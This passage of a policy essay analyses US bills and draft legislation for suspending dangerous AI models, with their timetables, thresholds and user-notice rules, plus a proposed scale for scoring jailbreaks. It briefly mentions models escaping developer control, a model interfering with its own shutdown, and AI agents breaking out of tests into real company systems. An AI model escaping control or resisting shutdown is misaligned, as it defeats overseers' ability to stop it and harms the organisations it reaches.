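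In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that under the draft only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. An outside evaluator who found such a risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

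Safety advocates objected mainly to the burden of proof. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate quoted in the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, complains that Commerce would have to explain why no alternative could prevent the disaster. The judge would also have to consider the harm to the developer. Calvin thinks these requirements could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

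In the same post, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the main House bill. He said a weaker shutdown power might make sense to someone who didn't trust the executive branch. A president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse that power more easily than most other powers, and two disputes involving Anthropic that year had made this more than a theoretical worry. According to TechNews, David Sacks attacked the draft for its lower threshold for counting as a frontier system, which he said could hurt start-ups and cover much of Silicon Valley.

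Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace dangers, and that the power to halt a model needed safeguards against abuse. Mowshowitz answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the government must be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards, because some AI disasters can't be undone. He added that the government already does this, as it did with Fable 5, but in a "terrible ad hoc fashion".

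Court approval needn't take long. Under the workplace safety law that Cimino had in mind, a judge can issue a restraining order before the employer has heard about the case, though the order lasts five days at most. Mowshowitz regards this as his own approach with "a fig leaf". The difference still matters, because an official who has to persuade a judge that night must at least write down the evidence. The emergency option in Anthropic's June framework would have gone further towards meeting Mowshowitz's objection by letting the agency act before it went to court.

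Cimino also said the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers. If so, it might not have prevented another letter like Lutnick's. By late October, Anthropic had promised to revise the draft, including its thresholds and its language on blocking models.

### The FRONTIER Act's timetable

The main bill before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has the most detailed timetable. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post in favour of the bill. The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Its thresholds of damage are almost the same as those in Anthropic's later draft, but the secretary would not have to ask a judge first.

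| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Licensed evaluator refers an imminent risk to the secretary | 72 hours |
| Developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem | Before the order, unless the danger is too close |
| Provisional order takes effect | When the developer receives it |
| Secretary informs Congress | 3 days |
| Developer asks for a hearing | 10 days |
| Secretary decides after the hearing | 30 days from the request |
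| Provisional order lapses | 45 days at most |
| Final order lapses | 90 days, renewable on a new finding |
| Secretary answers a request to lift the order | 14 days |

Each order would have to include a timeline for compliance and the conditions for ending the restriction. The secretary could limit an order to certain users, uses or ways of reaching the model, so the bill would allow every measure in the table of partial limits above. At the hearing, the secretary would have to hand over the information behind the order and show that the evidence was adequate. Anthropic got none of this with Lutnick's letter. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

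A weakness of the timetable is that, apart from constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse, a developer could lose a model for 45 days without a judge reviewing whether the danger was real. A developer that requested a hearing on the first day could shorten this to 37 days. The June suspension of Fable 5 lasted less than 19 days, so it would have fit within either period.

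Users get even less, because the bill sets no minimum notice for them and requires the secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones. They would depend on the developer to explain why their software had stopped working. The secretary could still give users time through the compliance timeline, and would then have to choose n, as in the formula.

That choice would depend mostly on the word "imminent", which the bill defines only as "present or impending". Suppose a possible incident would cause $1 billion of damage and a sudden shutdown would cost users $100 million. If the chance of the incident is one in a thousand each day, the expected harm is $1 million a day and, with τ at 10 days, the formula gives 23 days' notice. If the chance is one in a hundred, the expected harm is $10 million a day and the best notice is zero. Both risks pass the billion-dollar threshold, but the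 formula supports an immediate shutdown only for the second.

The bill may not have stopped the June letter either. Federal officials could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only under the bill, but Lutnick cited the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence services. A future secretary could give the same reason, and Anthropic would then have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the secretary's real reason.

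*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises Politico reporting that Trahan was rewriting the bill in November and might go ahead without Obernolte. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, so a new version may have better prospects. A rival Senate effort by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune had no public text when Semafor described it in September.

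### The kill switch bill and the superintelligence ban

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, is the only one of these bills that expressly requires developers to tell users about an order. Developers would have to do this "to the extent practicable" and explain how the order might affect users. The homeland security secretary could order anything from suspending particular accounts to a full shutdown. The secretary would also consider requiring large developers to build in gentler options, such as slowing a model down, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version.

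Its deadlines are much shorter than the FRONTIER Act's. A developer would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to answer. No answer would count as a refusal. The developer could go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. A judge could therefore be reviewing the case within the first week or two, but the order would stay in force while the secretary reconsidered.

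The power would apply only after an incident, such as unintended behaviour by a model that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage, or a model's interference with its own shutdown. A jailbreak that nobody had yet used to hurt anyone wouldn't normally qualify, so officials could not have used this law against Fable 5 on the evidence made public. The bill also excludes anything that happens in structured testing. It is unclear whether that exclusion covers an AI agent that breaks out of a test and into a real company's computers, as several did in the summer of 2026.

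A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has rules in place, with up to 20 years in prison for some violations. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. In a press release reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Sanders argued that people racing towards a cliff should brake and not just "ease up on the gas pedal".

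The formula supports Sanders's position if a system really could destroy humanity. Even a tiny daily chance of that makes h enormous, and no amount of disruption to users would justify waiting. But it is hard to decide which systems could do that. One definition in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

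If that reading is right, the ban could remove models that millions of people use, and the summary mentions no notice or transition period for them. But the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from AI systems, so some existing models might remain available with changes. A future version of the bill could ban new training immediately and give hospitals and businesses a deadline to stop using their current models. The bill is unlikely to become law soon, because President Trump opposes sweeping federal oversight of AI and the Democrats' new majorities are too small to override a veto on their own.

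### Scoring a jailbreak

None of these bills tells officials how to decide whether a particular jailbreak is an emergency. When the controls on Fable 5 ended, Anthropic proposed a scale for this, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It has four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker public models can do the same | The jailbreak speeds up even experts |
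| Breadth | It works for one narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known online |

The first two criteria measure how much an attacker gains, and the other two measure how soon the jailbreak could cause harm. Together they give a rough estimate of h. Anthropic says it would start deploying preliminary defences immediately after confirming the most severe kind of jailbreak, such as one that attackers were already using to devastate power grids or banks. It has set up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, but its proposal gives no response times for less serious cases.

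A government could set deadlines and restrictions according to a jailbreak's score. For a low-scoring jailbreak, it might give the developer 90 days to fix the problem without limiting the model. For a mid-scoring one, it might require the developer to block the affected function within a day. It might reserve suspension for jailbreaks at the top of the scale. Discoverability would need to be rescored after every announcement, since an order that describes a technique makes it easier to find.

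By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would have scored low for capability gain. The breadth score could reflect officials' worry about what else the jailbreak might unlock, but only if testers tried the technique on harder and more varied targets. Anthropic has an interest in how the scale works, as do Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which sell access to its models. A government laboratory should therefore do the scoring, or at least check it, in any case that might lead to an order.

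The FRONTIER Act would give such a scale some legal force. If the commerce secretary had published methods for judging the danger, a final order would have to include an assessment that applied them, but a provisional order would not.

### What users can prepare

Customers can make themselves less dependent on notice, most simply by testing a second model in advance. In June 2026, Opus 4.8 was a good fallback for Fable 5 only because Lutnick's letter applied to only two of Anthropic's models. The Pentagon's ban covered every Claude model. A fallback from another company protects against both kinds of order, and an open-weight model on the customer's own machines protects against any central shutdown, though it may be weaker and somebody has to maintain it.

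The insurer in the earlier example needed 20 working days to move its claims tool. Suppose it had kept a list of the programs that use the model, the 400 past claims with the right answers, and instructions already adjusted for a second model. A computer could then do much of the comparison overnight, and most of the remaining work would be the five days of live trial and approval. The insurer should repeat the test every few months because the fallback model changes too. It also needs to check what happens when a filter sends only some requests to an older model, since the tool's answers may then vary in quality between claims.

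Software that acts on its own needs further precautions. Jonathan Tam, of the law firm Baker McKenzie, advises companies to consider restricting what their AI systems may do and to have a way of suspending autonomous functions. If an agent loses access to its model halfway through paying 300 invoices, the company may not know which suppliers have been paid. If the agent records each step as it completes it, a person or another model can finish the job.

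Contracts can help with the remaining risk. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) suggests that companies discuss safety testing and incident reporting with their AI suppliers now, because these are likely to shape future contracts. A customer worried about sudden withdrawal could also ask its supplier to:

- pass on any order or retirement notice within 24 hours, unless the law forbids it
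- name the models inside its product and give warning before it changes them
- keep an older version available for a fixed period where that is lawful
- refund prepaid fees, and let the customer leave without penalty if an outage lasts more than, say, a week.

No supplier can promise to defy a government, and a small business with one subscription, such as a bakery, won't be able to negotiate its contract terms. Larger customers may be able to, and a supplier that accepts a term for them sometimes ends up offering it to everyone.

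Preparation also changes the government's calculation. If customers in the first example cut C from 100 to 40, with h at 5 and τ still at 10 days, the notice period given by the formula drops from a week to zero. The total cost still falls from 85 to 40, so users as a group are better off. But a firm that hasn't prepared would also lose its week of notice.
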